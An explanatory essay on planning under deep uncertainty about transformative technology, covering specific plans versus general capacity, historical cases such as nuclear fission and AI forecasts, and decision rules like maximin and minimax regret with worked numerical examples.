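# Preparing for surprises or planning for scenarios: robust strategies under deep uncertainty about transformative technology

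## What is the difference between preparing for surprises and planning for scenarios?

Societies often have to prepare for a new technology before anyone can say how it will develop. They can describe particular ways the future could go, which planners call scenarios, and write a plan for each. They can also build abilities that would be useful in many futures, including ones nobody has described. Most governments do some of both, and the practical dispute is about how much of each to do. Economists, decision theorists and operations researchers (who build mathematical models to help organisations choose) worked out much of the theory. Today the main dispute is over artificial intelligence.

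Suppose the council of a river town fears a spring flood. It could build a levee as high as the worst flood on record and plan how to evacuate the streets nearest the water. If the flood comes, the levee will probably do more good than anything else the council could have bought for the same money, but it is useless in a chemical spill or a long power cut. The council could instead pay for a trained emergency crew, spare generators, a reserve fund and a way to reach every household by phone. These would help less than the levee in a flood, but they would be of some help in most other emergencies.

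The levee is a *specific plan*, meaning preparation for one scenario or one named danger. The crew, the generators and the fund are *general capacity*, meaning people, institutions, stocks and tools that help against many dangers, including ones no one has described yet. The difference is one of degree. Evacuation routes planned for a flood also help after a spill, and a generator doesn't help if fraud empties the reserve fund.

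The more a planner knows, the further ahead they can usefully fix the details. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with a borrowed comparison between two journeys. Captain Cook could chart his voyage round the world years in advance. Lewis and Clark, setting out across the unexplored western United States, knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where or when, so they had to plan to choose their route as they went.

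### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. For example, an insurer that covers ten thousand similar houses faces risk. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is close to unique.

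Knight added an awkward qualification: he thought that for a person facing a single decision, it makes no practical difference whether the odds rest on measurement, because that person turns an opinion into odds anyway, as "a successes in b trials", and then treats those odds like any others. The distinction matters more to someone who can pool many cases, as an insurer does. A technology that remakes an economy arrives once, so a government has no similar cases to pool, and people still dispute whether it should act on its best guess at the odds or choose in some other way.

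In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa turned the distinction into a classification that became standard in decision theory. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes their definitions. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful". All three definitions take the possible outcomes as given, as when a gambler at a crooked roulette wheel doesn't know the odds but knows which numbers could come up.

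Walker and colleagues wanted a scale that covered deeper uncertainty. They put complete determinism, which nobody attains, at the top and four levels of uncertainty below it.

*Statistical uncertainty* is uncertainty that people can describe in statistical terms. The operator of a large data centre can say roughly how many hard drives will fail this year, but not which ones. That estimate is reliable only if the past data come from conditions like those ahead. Failure rates from a cooled hall are a poor guide to how the same drives will fare in a hot shed.

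*Scenario uncertainty* begins where people can set out a range of outcomes but don't understand the mechanisms well enough to put a probability on any of them. For example, an analyst can write low, middle and high cases for the electricity that data centres will use in 2040, with different assumptions about chips, demand and power grids, but has no sound basis for saying that one case is twice as likely as another.

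*Recognised ignorance* is deeper, since people know neither the statistics nor how the parts of the system affect one another. For example, anyone who draws a low case and a high case for the speed of AI research once AI systems do most of it is guessing at the equations as well as the numbers. Further research may reduce this kind of ignorance, but Walker and colleagues point out that it can also make matters look worse by uncovering complications no one had suspected.

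The lowest level is *total ignorance*, in which "we do not even know that we do not know". Examples have to come from the past, because anyone who could name a current one would no longer be totally ignorant of it. For most of the 1930s, nearly all physicists were in this state about nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces. Experimenters split uranium in 1934 by firing neutrons at it, but they did not recognise what they had done.

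*Deep Uncertainty*, a later encyclopedia article by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, adds a level for futures that people can rank as more or less likely without giving numbers. At the level below, people can list possible futures but not rank them, either because they don't know enough or because the decision-makers cannot agree. At the lowest level, people know only that they don't know. The term *deep uncertainty* covers the last two levels. It means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes, the model linking actions to outcomes, or the full list of possibilities.

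That broad definition covers two different problems. Planners may have a complete list of possible futures but no probabilities for them, in which case they can still test a policy against each one. If the list is incomplete, however, a policy can pass every test and still fail in a future they left out.

### Robustness, flexibility, adaptability and resilience

Writers on the subject often use these words as if they meant the same thing. The river town helps to keep them apart.

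A *robust* policy does acceptably well across a wide range of futures that people have considered. For the council, this means building the levee high enough for every flood its engineers have modelled, in both wet and dry decades. *Flexibility* is having easy ways to change course later. The council gains it by buying the strip of land behind the levee, so it can widen the base if needed. *Adaptability* is the ability to notice that conditions have changed and act on it. A council that owns the strip but has nobody reading the river gauge is flexible but not very adaptable. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb a shock, limit the damage and recover, so it matters once the streets have flooded. Its usual opposite is *anticipation*, which means predicting a danger and preventing it.

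Walker and colleagues recommend robust or adaptive plans for very uncertain situations. An adaptive plan is one that people can easily modify, which includes some of what the river town calls flexibility. The labels matter less than the tradeoffs between these qualities, since a council can gain one by giving up some of another, as when it builds a taller levee by spending money from its reserve fund.

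### Futures on the list and futures off it

Of the four, robustness is the easiest to mistake for general readiness. A policy is robust if it does well across the futures that people have considered. Mogensen and Thorstad make this limit explicit when they describe an option as robustly satisfactory with respect to the whole collection of "(known)" possibilities. A policy can do well across every future on a list and still fail badly in one that nobody listed.

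Adding more scenarios helps less than one might hope. Traditional scenario planners work with two or three stories about the future. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert used a computer to compare carbon tax and technology subsidy policies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions, which is a far harder test. But all 1,611 came from varying the numbers inside one model of the economy, so none could include an event for which the model had no variable. Similarly, the council could test its levee against a thousand river levels without ever considering a chemical spill.

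A policy that holds up in every future people have thought of may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in futures they haven't. Some of the things that protect a policy against known dangers, such as spare money and room to retreat, would presumably help against unknown ones. But a future nobody listed may break an assumption that all the listed ones share. Mogensen and Thorstad, who raise the argument that robustness to known futures carries over to unknown ones in a footnote, say they aren't sure they would endorse it. Their uncertainty seems right if we don't know what makes the policy robust.

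An event can also surprise some people and not others. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel cite the global recession that followed the American mortgage crisis of 2007 as an event outside most people's expectations, but note that some had forecast the mortgage crisis itself. Knight allowed for events that surprise everyone, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that he hesitated to call the failure to foresee them an error of judgement. The two kinds of surprise are hard to tell apart beforehand, and a finance ministry that has never heard of a danger is equally unready whether or not an obscure specialist has written about it.

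Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, takes it as settled that experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised", and warns that advice given as predictions can damage both trust and decisions. The strength of his argument in the case of transformative technology depends partly on how well people have foreseen such technology before.

### Nuclear energy in 1933

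On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The next day *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine".

Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the report at length and defends Rutherford. He was discussing experiments that used an accelerator to fire protons at nuclei. He was right about that method, because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons hit a nucleus, and the beam uses far more energy than the hits release.

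The defence is only partly convincing, because accounts of the speech differ. In one, Rutherford confined the remark to present means and present knowledge. In another, he said he believed people were not likely ever to control atomic energy to any commercial purpose. The public got the second, more sweeping version. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried the news to New Zealand, Rutherford's birthplace, under the words "A theory exploded". The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford foresaw a dreadful weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. If so, the leading authority's public forecast was not his own opinion, and a government that relied on it would still have gone wrong.

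Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech and kept thinking about it as he walked around London. He later said the answer came to him while he was crossing a street. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions and release four, then eight, and so on. Eighty doublings make about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly one for every nucleus in half a kilogram of uranium.

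The American Nuclear Society article *Anniversary* dates Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction to 12 September 1933 and adds that it worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. Szilard was vaguer about the date, and the claim that it worked first time is too generous. He knew of no element that could sustain the reaction. His favourite candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. The patent he first filed in 1934 relied largely on reactions between beryllium and carbon that would not have run. The physicists he approached were unenthusiastic, and an attempt to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one failed. Researchers in a Berlin laboratory discovered fission, the reaction he needed, at the end of 1938.

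If a government had believed Szilard in 1934 and written a specific plan, it would have bought beryllium. His guess was mistaken, but the work he did on it was still useful. That summer, he and T. A. Chalmers used radium at a London hospital to show that its gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. This gave physicists a neutron source that later proved valuable for studying uranium, because they could distinguish the slow neutrons they sent in from the fast ones that came out. When the news of fission arrived, Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and had little catching up to do.

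A story like this can mislead, because people retell it for how it ended. Many other speculative schemes of the time led nowhere, and a sceptic who dismissed them all would have had an excellent record until 1938.

### Forecasts of AI, 2024 to 2026

The record on AI is useful because forecasters wrote down numbers in advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

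Some of the gaps between forecasts and outcomes are large. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote in October. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

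He gives two explanations for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This is natural when you have two scenarios and no odds for either, but it produces a forecast that matches neither scenario. He also misread the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but someone who sees the first rise only as a gain of two points will expect 10% to be followed by 12%.

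The misses are not fully independent, since one underlying trend that runs faster than people assumed can outpace many forecasts at once. Forecasters also got some things right. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. One detailed scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, did well too. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed it described. The difficulty for a government in early 2025 was that respected people disagreed about which scenario would prove accurate, and such disagreement is part of deep uncertainty.

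In each of these misses, the AI forecasters were answering a question someone had thought to ask, but they got the number or the date wrong. A government could have protected itself against much of this error by testing its policies against progress several times faster than the median forecast. In 1933, a similar precaution, such as considering a wider range of estimates for the yield of Rutherford's proton beams, would not have helped anyone anticipate fission.

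## Why might general capacity protect better than plans for particular futures?

The case for general capacity rests on four claims:

1. The dangers that do the most damage are often not the ones people predicted.
2. Possible futures far outnumber the plans a society can afford.
3. A plan for the wrong future wastes resources or does harm.
4. Some capacities help in most futures.

If all four claims hold, a society that can't tell which future is coming should put much of its effort into those capacities. The claims don't determine exactly how much, and some are better supported than others.

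### Surprises and successful predictions

*Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, describes a world in which "many, perhaps most, serious risks are surprises". This would be hard to check against history. Dangers that people foresee and prevent don't become disasters, so any list of disasters will overstate the share that were surprises.

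Christchurch, New Zealand, benefited from predicting hazards. In the 1990s, engineers, businesses and officials there studied how natural hazards would affect the city's essential services, and their 1997 report prompted many upgrades. Helm writes in *Managing Extraordinary Risks* that when major earthquakes struck 13 years later, those upgrades left critical services undamaged or quick to restore. Helm, an adviser in the New Zealand prime minister's department, mostly argues for relying more on resilience, so he had no motive to exaggerate the value of hazard studies.

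Surprises do serious damage often enough that nobody should prepare only for the dangers on a list. This is a weaker claim, and the forecasts of nuclear energy and AI support it.

### Counting futures

Suppose a government asks ten yes-or-no questions about AI, such as whether progress will speed up, whether a few companies will control the best systems, and whether rival countries will cooperate. The answers can combine into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different futures. An office that wrote one plan a week would need almost 20 years to cover them, and an eleventh question would double the work.

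A detailed story about the future is less likely than it feels. If a story has eight independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. But if one cause drives all eight steps, so that they happen or fail together, the story is 80% likely.

The reply to both calculations is that a plan can work without every detail coming true. The river town's evacuation plan needs the water to rise and the roads to stay open, but it works in April or May and under any mayor. If a plan depends on only three of the ten answers, it suits 128 of the 1,024 futures, and eight such plans cover them all. Likewise, a plan that needs only three of the story's eight steps has about a 51% chance of being useful. A planner has to count the situations that call for different actions, which may be few.

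Some futures are also much more likely than others. If each of the ten questions independently has an 80% chance of going the expected way, only 56 of the 1,024 futures include two or fewer unexpected outcomes, but those 56 have a combined probability of 68%. A planner who knew this could ignore most of the other futures. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, recommended something similar for energy policy after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and countering any others as they occurred.

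That advice needs at least a rough ranking of the dangers, which people under deep uncertainty may not have. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had already described the other difficulty, that people can imagine endless dangers, so a society can exhaust itself guarding against ones that never arrive. The arithmetic rules out a separate plan for every detailed future, but it gives no reason to reject a handful of broad plans.

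### When preparation makes things worse

A levee on a river that never floods wastes money. Showing that preparation does harm is harder, but *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (Clark, 1980) collects historical cases in which it did.

Clark's most extreme case is the European witch hunts, a response to a danger that did not exist. For about two centuries, authorities tried to protect people from witches by torturing suspects and burning those who confessed. Clark puts the death toll at half a million, though historians now usually estimate 40,000 to 60,000. More inquisitors found more supposed witches, which justified hiring more inquisitors. In 1610 the inquisitor Alonso de Salazar y Frías reviewed the trials at Logroño in Spain and found no case of actual witchcraft. He ordered an end to torture and demanded independent evidence for accusations, after which the number of trials fell sharply.

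Clark's other cases are more useful for judging plans, because the dangers were real and the plans worked at first. The spruce budworm, an insect that kills conifers, used to break out in Canadian forests every 30 years or more. Each outbreak destroyed the older trees the budworms fed on, so they starved and a young forest grew back. In the 1950s managers in New Brunswick stopped an outbreak with insecticide, but saving the mature trees also preserved the budworms' food supply. Budworms then spread through the whole province, and the managers had to keep spraying to prevent an epidemic worse than the one they had stopped.

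He found the same pattern elsewhere. American levees and dams held back ordinary floods, so people moved onto the flood plains, and the rare flood that overtopped the defences did unprecedented damage. Rangers in national parks put out small fires, which let brush build up and feed enormous ones. Corn growers planted a single high-yield strain across huge areas, and a disease it couldn't resist destroyed much of the crop. They recovered because some resistant strains were still available.

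In each of these cases, people prepared for a danger that did come, but by removing its small, frequent forms they made the system more vulnerable to its large, rare ones. This is more troubling than the third claim, because better forecasts of the original danger would not have helped.

But Clark chose his cases, and some are weaker than he suggests. American farmers increased their use of insecticides more than tenfold between 1947 and 1974 while the share of crops lost to insects doubled, but he concedes that changes in how farmers tilled the land explain part of the rise. Growing flood losses don't prove that the levees were a mistake, because people also earned a living on the protected land. Later events have most undermined Clark's view of German measles. He thought that vaccinating children would leave adults open to severe attacks, and preferred to let children catch the disease.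 The United States kept vaccinating, and by 2004 the disease no longer circulated there.

Clark's remedy was to accept that policies will fail and design them to fail gently, which he called "soft-fail" design. Managers then treat each policy as an experiment, watch the results and adjust the policy, which is known as *adaptive management*. Clark saw a rough comparison in drug regulation. The United States tested new drugs at length before sale, while Britain released them sooner and relied on monitoring patients afterwards. The studies he cited favoured the British approach, though he warned that they were far from definitive. He also wanted regulators to run smaller, local experiments so that one region could learn from another's mistakes.

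### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Wildavsky turned this line of thought into a general theory in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he describes anticipation as control "by a central mind" and says resilience includes learning from dangers that have already appeared. In his medical examples, banning the sale of a drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can invent new treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience.

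Wildavsky thought modern societies spent too much on anticipation. When a regulator demands proof of safety before anyone may try something new, people lose its benefits and the knowledge they would have gained from its failures. He called this demand "trial without error". He drew support from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations living in harsh, variable climates coped better with extremes than populations in mild, stable ones. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes the lesson that "low stability seems to introduce high resilience".

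*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a sociologist's review, explains Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, which holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. For example, an economy that lets weak firms close will adapt better than one that rescues them all.

Wildavsky wrote that resilience is inferior only under "rather strict conditions", which he listed as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". The book reduces these conditions to two questions. The table gives his answers as Short reports them, with an example of each case.

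| Can people predict the danger? | Do they know what to do about it? | Wildavsky's advice | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anticipation | Spring floods on a well-measured river |
| Yes | No | More resilience, less anticipation | A pest that returns every year and that no known spray controls |
| No | Yes | More resilience, less anticipation | House fires, which a crew can put out but not foresee |
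| No | No | Resilience | The effects of a technology nobody has built |

Anticipation is clearly the better strategy in only one of the table's four rows, but the table doesn't show how many real dangers fall in that row. A river town's most common emergencies may all fall there, for example. The table also treats knowledge as fixed, though people can often pay to learn more. If they can see a pest coming but don't know how to stop it, they can fund research on that pest. Such research is preparation for a specific danger, and if it succeeds, anticipation becomes the better strategy.

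Wildavsky's statements are more moderate than his reputation suggests. In 1979 he wrote that the choice was how to balance anticipation and resilience, and that relying entirely on resilience would overload a society's ability to respond. He and Weiner had accepted that people must anticipate harms from which they could not recover. Katzman (1988), reviewing the book in the *Cato Journal*, thought anticipation suited familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and that a general capacity to respond might be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. This doesn't settle what to do about a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic.

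### What general capacity consists of

The case for general capacity depends on the claim that some capacities help in most futures. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, lists organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication, all of which people can use to solve problems they did not foresee. Variety is another such capacity. In a 1979 letter, Aaron Wildavsky opposed relying on any single source of energy, because a change in climate might weaken solar power and nuclear power might prove too dangerous or too expensive.

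Of these, he put the most weight on wealth, and summed up his view as "Richer is safer". As evidence he compared two earthquakes. One near Los Angeles in 1971 killed about 65 people. A slightly weaker one the next year devastated Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, and killed thousands of people by even the lowest estimates. He put the toll there in the tens of thousands, which is higher than most estimates.

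This comparison supports him less than it first seems to, because the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city centre. California also had decades of building rules written specifically for earthquakes, so Los Angeles was protected partly by a specific plan that wealth had made affordable. Katzman raises a different doubt, that wealth and health go together over the long run of history but not always at the margin. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer.

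Short disagrees with Wildavsky about where the gains in safety came from. Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards were old ones that researchers had only just discovered, and that governments probably improved health by monitoring for such dangers in advance. If he is right, some of the safety that Wildavsky credits to trial and error came from anticipation.

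Errors can also harm some people more than others. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, describes large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown and adds that "Some come to grief". Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms and gave little attention to who receives them. Short thinks this leaves out fairness, since people harmed by someone else's experiment may get little of the benefit. General capacity can answer part of this objection if it includes compensation for the people harmed. Katzman was surprised that Wildavsky criticised the American system of injury lawsuits, which provides some of that compensation.

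### Collingridge's dilemma

Wildavsky's two questions are about what people know at one moment. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, considered how people's knowledge and their ability to act on it change over time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so entwined with the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

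The motor car was one of his examples. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Later generations worried about crashes, air pollution and congestion, but by then they had built their suburbs around driving. The budworm managers were similarly stuck once the forest depended on their spraying.

Collingridge did not expect forecasting to improve enough to resolve the dilemma, so he proposed making decisions that people can correct later. A decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply, and if the mistake does limited damage in the meantime. This favours technologies built in small units, with short construction times and little dedicated infrastructure. For example, a country that builds many small power stations can stop after the tenth if they perform poorly, while a country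 that commits to a few huge reactors may not learn of a design fault until it has paid for them all.

His advice adds to Wildavsky's that a society needs correctable choices as well as general resources, because even a rich and well-organised society may see an error clearly and be unable to undo it. However, small units often cost more for the same output. A government also can't keep a technology correctable if private firms and consumers come to depend on it faster than anyone can monitor its effects.

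### Capacity for which shocks?

The most serious objection to general capacity is that any capacity helps against some kinds of shocks and is useless against others. When the earthquake of March 2011 cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the backup generators started as intended. They would have protected the plant against almost any ordinary power failure. Less than an hour later, the tsunami from the same earthquake flooded nearly all of them. Short notes that backups work only if they don't fail for the same reason as the thing they back up.

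In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle published a theory of why well-designed systems fail like this, which they called *highly optimized tolerance*. Their main example is a model forest on a grid. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and each spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A designer who knows where sparks usually fall can plant trees densely and put most of the firebreaks in those places. The forest then yields a lot of timber and loses little to the expected sparks, but it is extremely sensitive to small gaps in a firebreak and to sparks in unexpected places.

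A simpler case makes the tradeoff easy to calculate. A forester manages a 120-acre strip of forest where nine in ten fires start in the westernmost 24 acres. She can build four firebreaks, which divide the strip into five blocks and confine each fire to one block. The best layout divides the west into three blocks of 8 acres and the east into two blocks of 48, so the average fire burns 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 48 = 12 acres. If she ignored the pattern and made five equal blocks, every fire would burn 24 acres. Then a new road brings campers to the east, and nine in ten fires start there instead.

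| Layout | Average loss with the expected pattern | Average loss with the pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected pattern | 12 acres | 44 acres |
| Five equal blocks | 24 acres | 24 acres |

This supports part of the case for general capacity. The tuned layout halves the loss when the forester is right and nearly doubles it when the forester is wrong, even if the forester's work is careful. Clark's corn growers were in the same position, with a crop very well suited to the conditions they had planned for.

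But as long as the expected pattern holds, the equal blocks lose an average of 12 acres more per fire. If the forester cares only about the average loss, the equal layout is better only when the chance of a reversal is above 37.5%. Someone who especially fears very large fires would switch at a lower chance. In 2002 Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer added that kind of caution to Carlson and Doyle's model, and their designs made enormous fires far less likely. So designers can reduce this fragility if they stop aiming only for the best average result.

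Carlson and Doyle's theory also gives reason to doubt that any capacity is fully general. The equal blocks protect against fires that start in unexpected places, but not against a beetle that flies over firebreaks. An emergency crew has a similar limitation, because its members trained on past emergencies. Common Dreams (2013) likewise warns that making a system very resilient in one way can reduce its resilience in others. Yu, Schoon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward General Principles for Resilience Engineering*, look for conditions that make infrastructure resilient "in a universal way", and call it a grand challenge to keep infrastructure working through unknowable risks.

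The Common Dreams article suggests that part of the answer is what it calls response diversity, which means having different ways of doing the same thing. Two identical generators in one basement would fail in the same flood. A generator, a rooftop battery and an agreement to borrow power from the next town are less likely to fail together, even in an event nobody has described. The river town's council can test its own preparations by asking what single event would disable the crew, the generators and the reserve fund at once.

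## How can a policy be chosen without agreed probabilities?

The forester with the 120-acre strip could choose using a single probability. If the chance that the fires would move east was above 37.5%, the equal blocks lost less on average. A government preparing for a new technology often has no such probability, or has several from experts who disagree. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without probabilities. Each rule needs a list of possible futures and a score for every policy in each future.

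Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the choice into two steps. The planner first drops every *dominated* policy. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Hardly anyone objects to this step. The planner then has to choose among the remaining policies. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable methods for doing this but no best one, and they quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

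### Four rules and a worked table

Suppose a government can afford one of three programmes: a detailed plan for an engineered pathogen, a detailed plan for sudden job losses, or general capacity. It considers four futures: someone releases a pathogen, AI destroys many jobs within a year or two, someone breaks the encryption that protects banks and phones, or change comes slowly enough for existing institutions to cope. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

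| | Engineered pathogen | Sudden job loss | Broken encryption | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen plan | 90 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Jobs plan | 30 | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| General capacity | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

No programme dominates another, because each plan scores highest in its own future but scores below general capacity in the other two. In the formulas below, u(a, s) is the score of policy a in future s, best(s) is the highest score any available policy gets in s, and # counts futures.

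The statistician Abraham Wald developed *maximin* in the 1940s. The planner looks only at each policy's worst score and takes the policy whose worst score is highest:

maxₐ minₛ u(a, s)

The worst scores are 20, 20 and 50, so general capacity wins. Maximin is extremely cautious. In a smaller example, a health ministry can leave a research fund in the bank or spend it on a new vaccine technology. If the technology disappoints, saving scores 10 and spending scores 9. If it works, saving still scores 10 and spending scores 100. Under maximin the ministry leaves the money in the bank, giving up a possible gain of 90 points to avoid a possible loss of one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, also describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

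*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, avoids this. Regret is the gap, in a given future, between a policy's result and the best result any available policy would have had there. The planner takes the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

r(a, s) = best(s) − u(a, s)

minₐ maxₛ r(a, s)

| Regret | Engineered pathogen | Sudden job loss | Broken encryption | Slow change | Largest |
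|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen plan | 0 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Jobs plan | 60 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| General capacity | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

General capacity is again the choice. But the choice changes in the vaccine example, because spending the fund risks a regret of 1 and saving it risks a regret of 90. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse the two rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

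Climate researchers use minimax regret when their models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared policies that were each the best under one set of modelling assumptions, much as the pathogen plan is the best programme for a pathogen. The researchers calculated what each policy would lose if other assumptions turned out to be true. They chose the policy with the smallest maximum across 100 regret values, and it called for cutting emissions faster.

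The *domain criterion* comes from the management scientist Martin Starr, who published it in 1962. In its simplest form, the planner counts the futures in which each policy does best:

maxₐ #{s : u(a, s) = best(s)}

General capacity does best in two of the four futures and each plan in one. This count gives a narrow win the same weight as a huge one, which is a weakness if the stakes differ. Analysts can also consider every way of dividing 100% probability among the four futures and count how often each programme has the highest expected score. If every division gets equal weight, general capacity comes first in about 68% of them and each plan in about 16%.

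Under *robust satisficing*, the planner sets a threshold t for a result that is good enough and takes the policy that reaches it most often:

maxₐ #{s : u(a, s) ≥ t}

With a threshold of 50, general capacity passes in all four futures and each plan passes in one. Another version of this rule counts probability assignments instead of futures. Planners can also set the threshold for regret rather than the score.

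### How much depends on the scores

All four rules favour general capacity here. So does a plain average, which treats the futures as equally likely and gives 57.5 for general capacity and 45 for each plan. A planner can learn something from the table without settling the philosophical question of whether these rules are sound.

It helps to work out what someone would have to believe to prefer a specific plan. Let p be the probability of the pathogen, with the rest spread evenly over the other three futures. The pathogen plan's expected score is 30 + 60p, and general capacity's is about 56.7 + 3.3p. The pathogen plan has the higher expected score only if p is above 8/17, or about 47%.

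That figure depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. If slow change is the only alternative to the pathogen, the plan beats general capacity once the pathogen's probability exceeds 25%, because general capacity has little advantage when nothing much happens. If broken encryption is the only alternative, the threshold is about 57%. Officials who can't agree whether the chance of a pathogen is 2% or 15% can still agree that it's below 25%, so on these scores they can choose general capacity without settling their disagreement.

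The scores themselves could still be wrong. Suppose the government overestimated its general capacity by 15 points in every future, so that the true scores are 45, 45, 45 and 35.

| Rule | Original scores | General capacity cut by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst score) | General capacity, 50 against 20 | General capacity, 35 against 20 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | General capacity, 30 against 60 | General capacity, 45 against 60 |
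| Domain criterion (futures where it does best, including ties) | General capacity, 2 against 1 | Either plan, 2 against 1 |
| Robust satisficing (futures at 50 or above) | General capacity, 4 against 1 | Either plan, 1 against 0 |
| Average | General capacity, 57.5 against 45 | Either plan, 45 against 42.5 |

The share of probability assignments in which general capacity comes first also falls, from 68% to about 19%. Minimax regret and maximin would still favour it until the cut reached 30 points. Satisficing is much more sensitive to the size of the cut, since general capacity still passes in three futures after a 10-point cut but in none after an 11-point cut. The result also depends on the threshold. After the 15-point cut, lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 would put general capacity ahead again, with passes in three futures compared with two for each plan.

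Much of the case for general capacity therefore depends on how well a general-purpose crew, fund or agency performs in an emergency it didn't train for, rather than on forecasting. Two officials could agree completely about which futures are possible and still choose differently because one rates that performance at 60 and the other at 45.

### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which uses a computer model to score policies across thousands of futures, too many to score by hand.

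RDM grew out of an argument about combat simulations. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet sailed for the South Atlantic. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. RDM is based on the idea that analysts can still learn from a model that predicts badly if they run it under many different assumptions and see which ones a plan depends on.

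In traditional analysis, people first agree on a forecast and then look for the policy that suits it. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) describes robust decision making (RDM) as reversing this order. People begin with a proposed policy and search for the conditions that would make it fail.

Before anyone runs a model, the people involved in the decision list the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they can take, the relationships that link actions to results, and the measures they will use to judge success. For the river town, these might be the size of future floods, the height of the levee, a model of how water spreads through the streets, and the cost of the damage.

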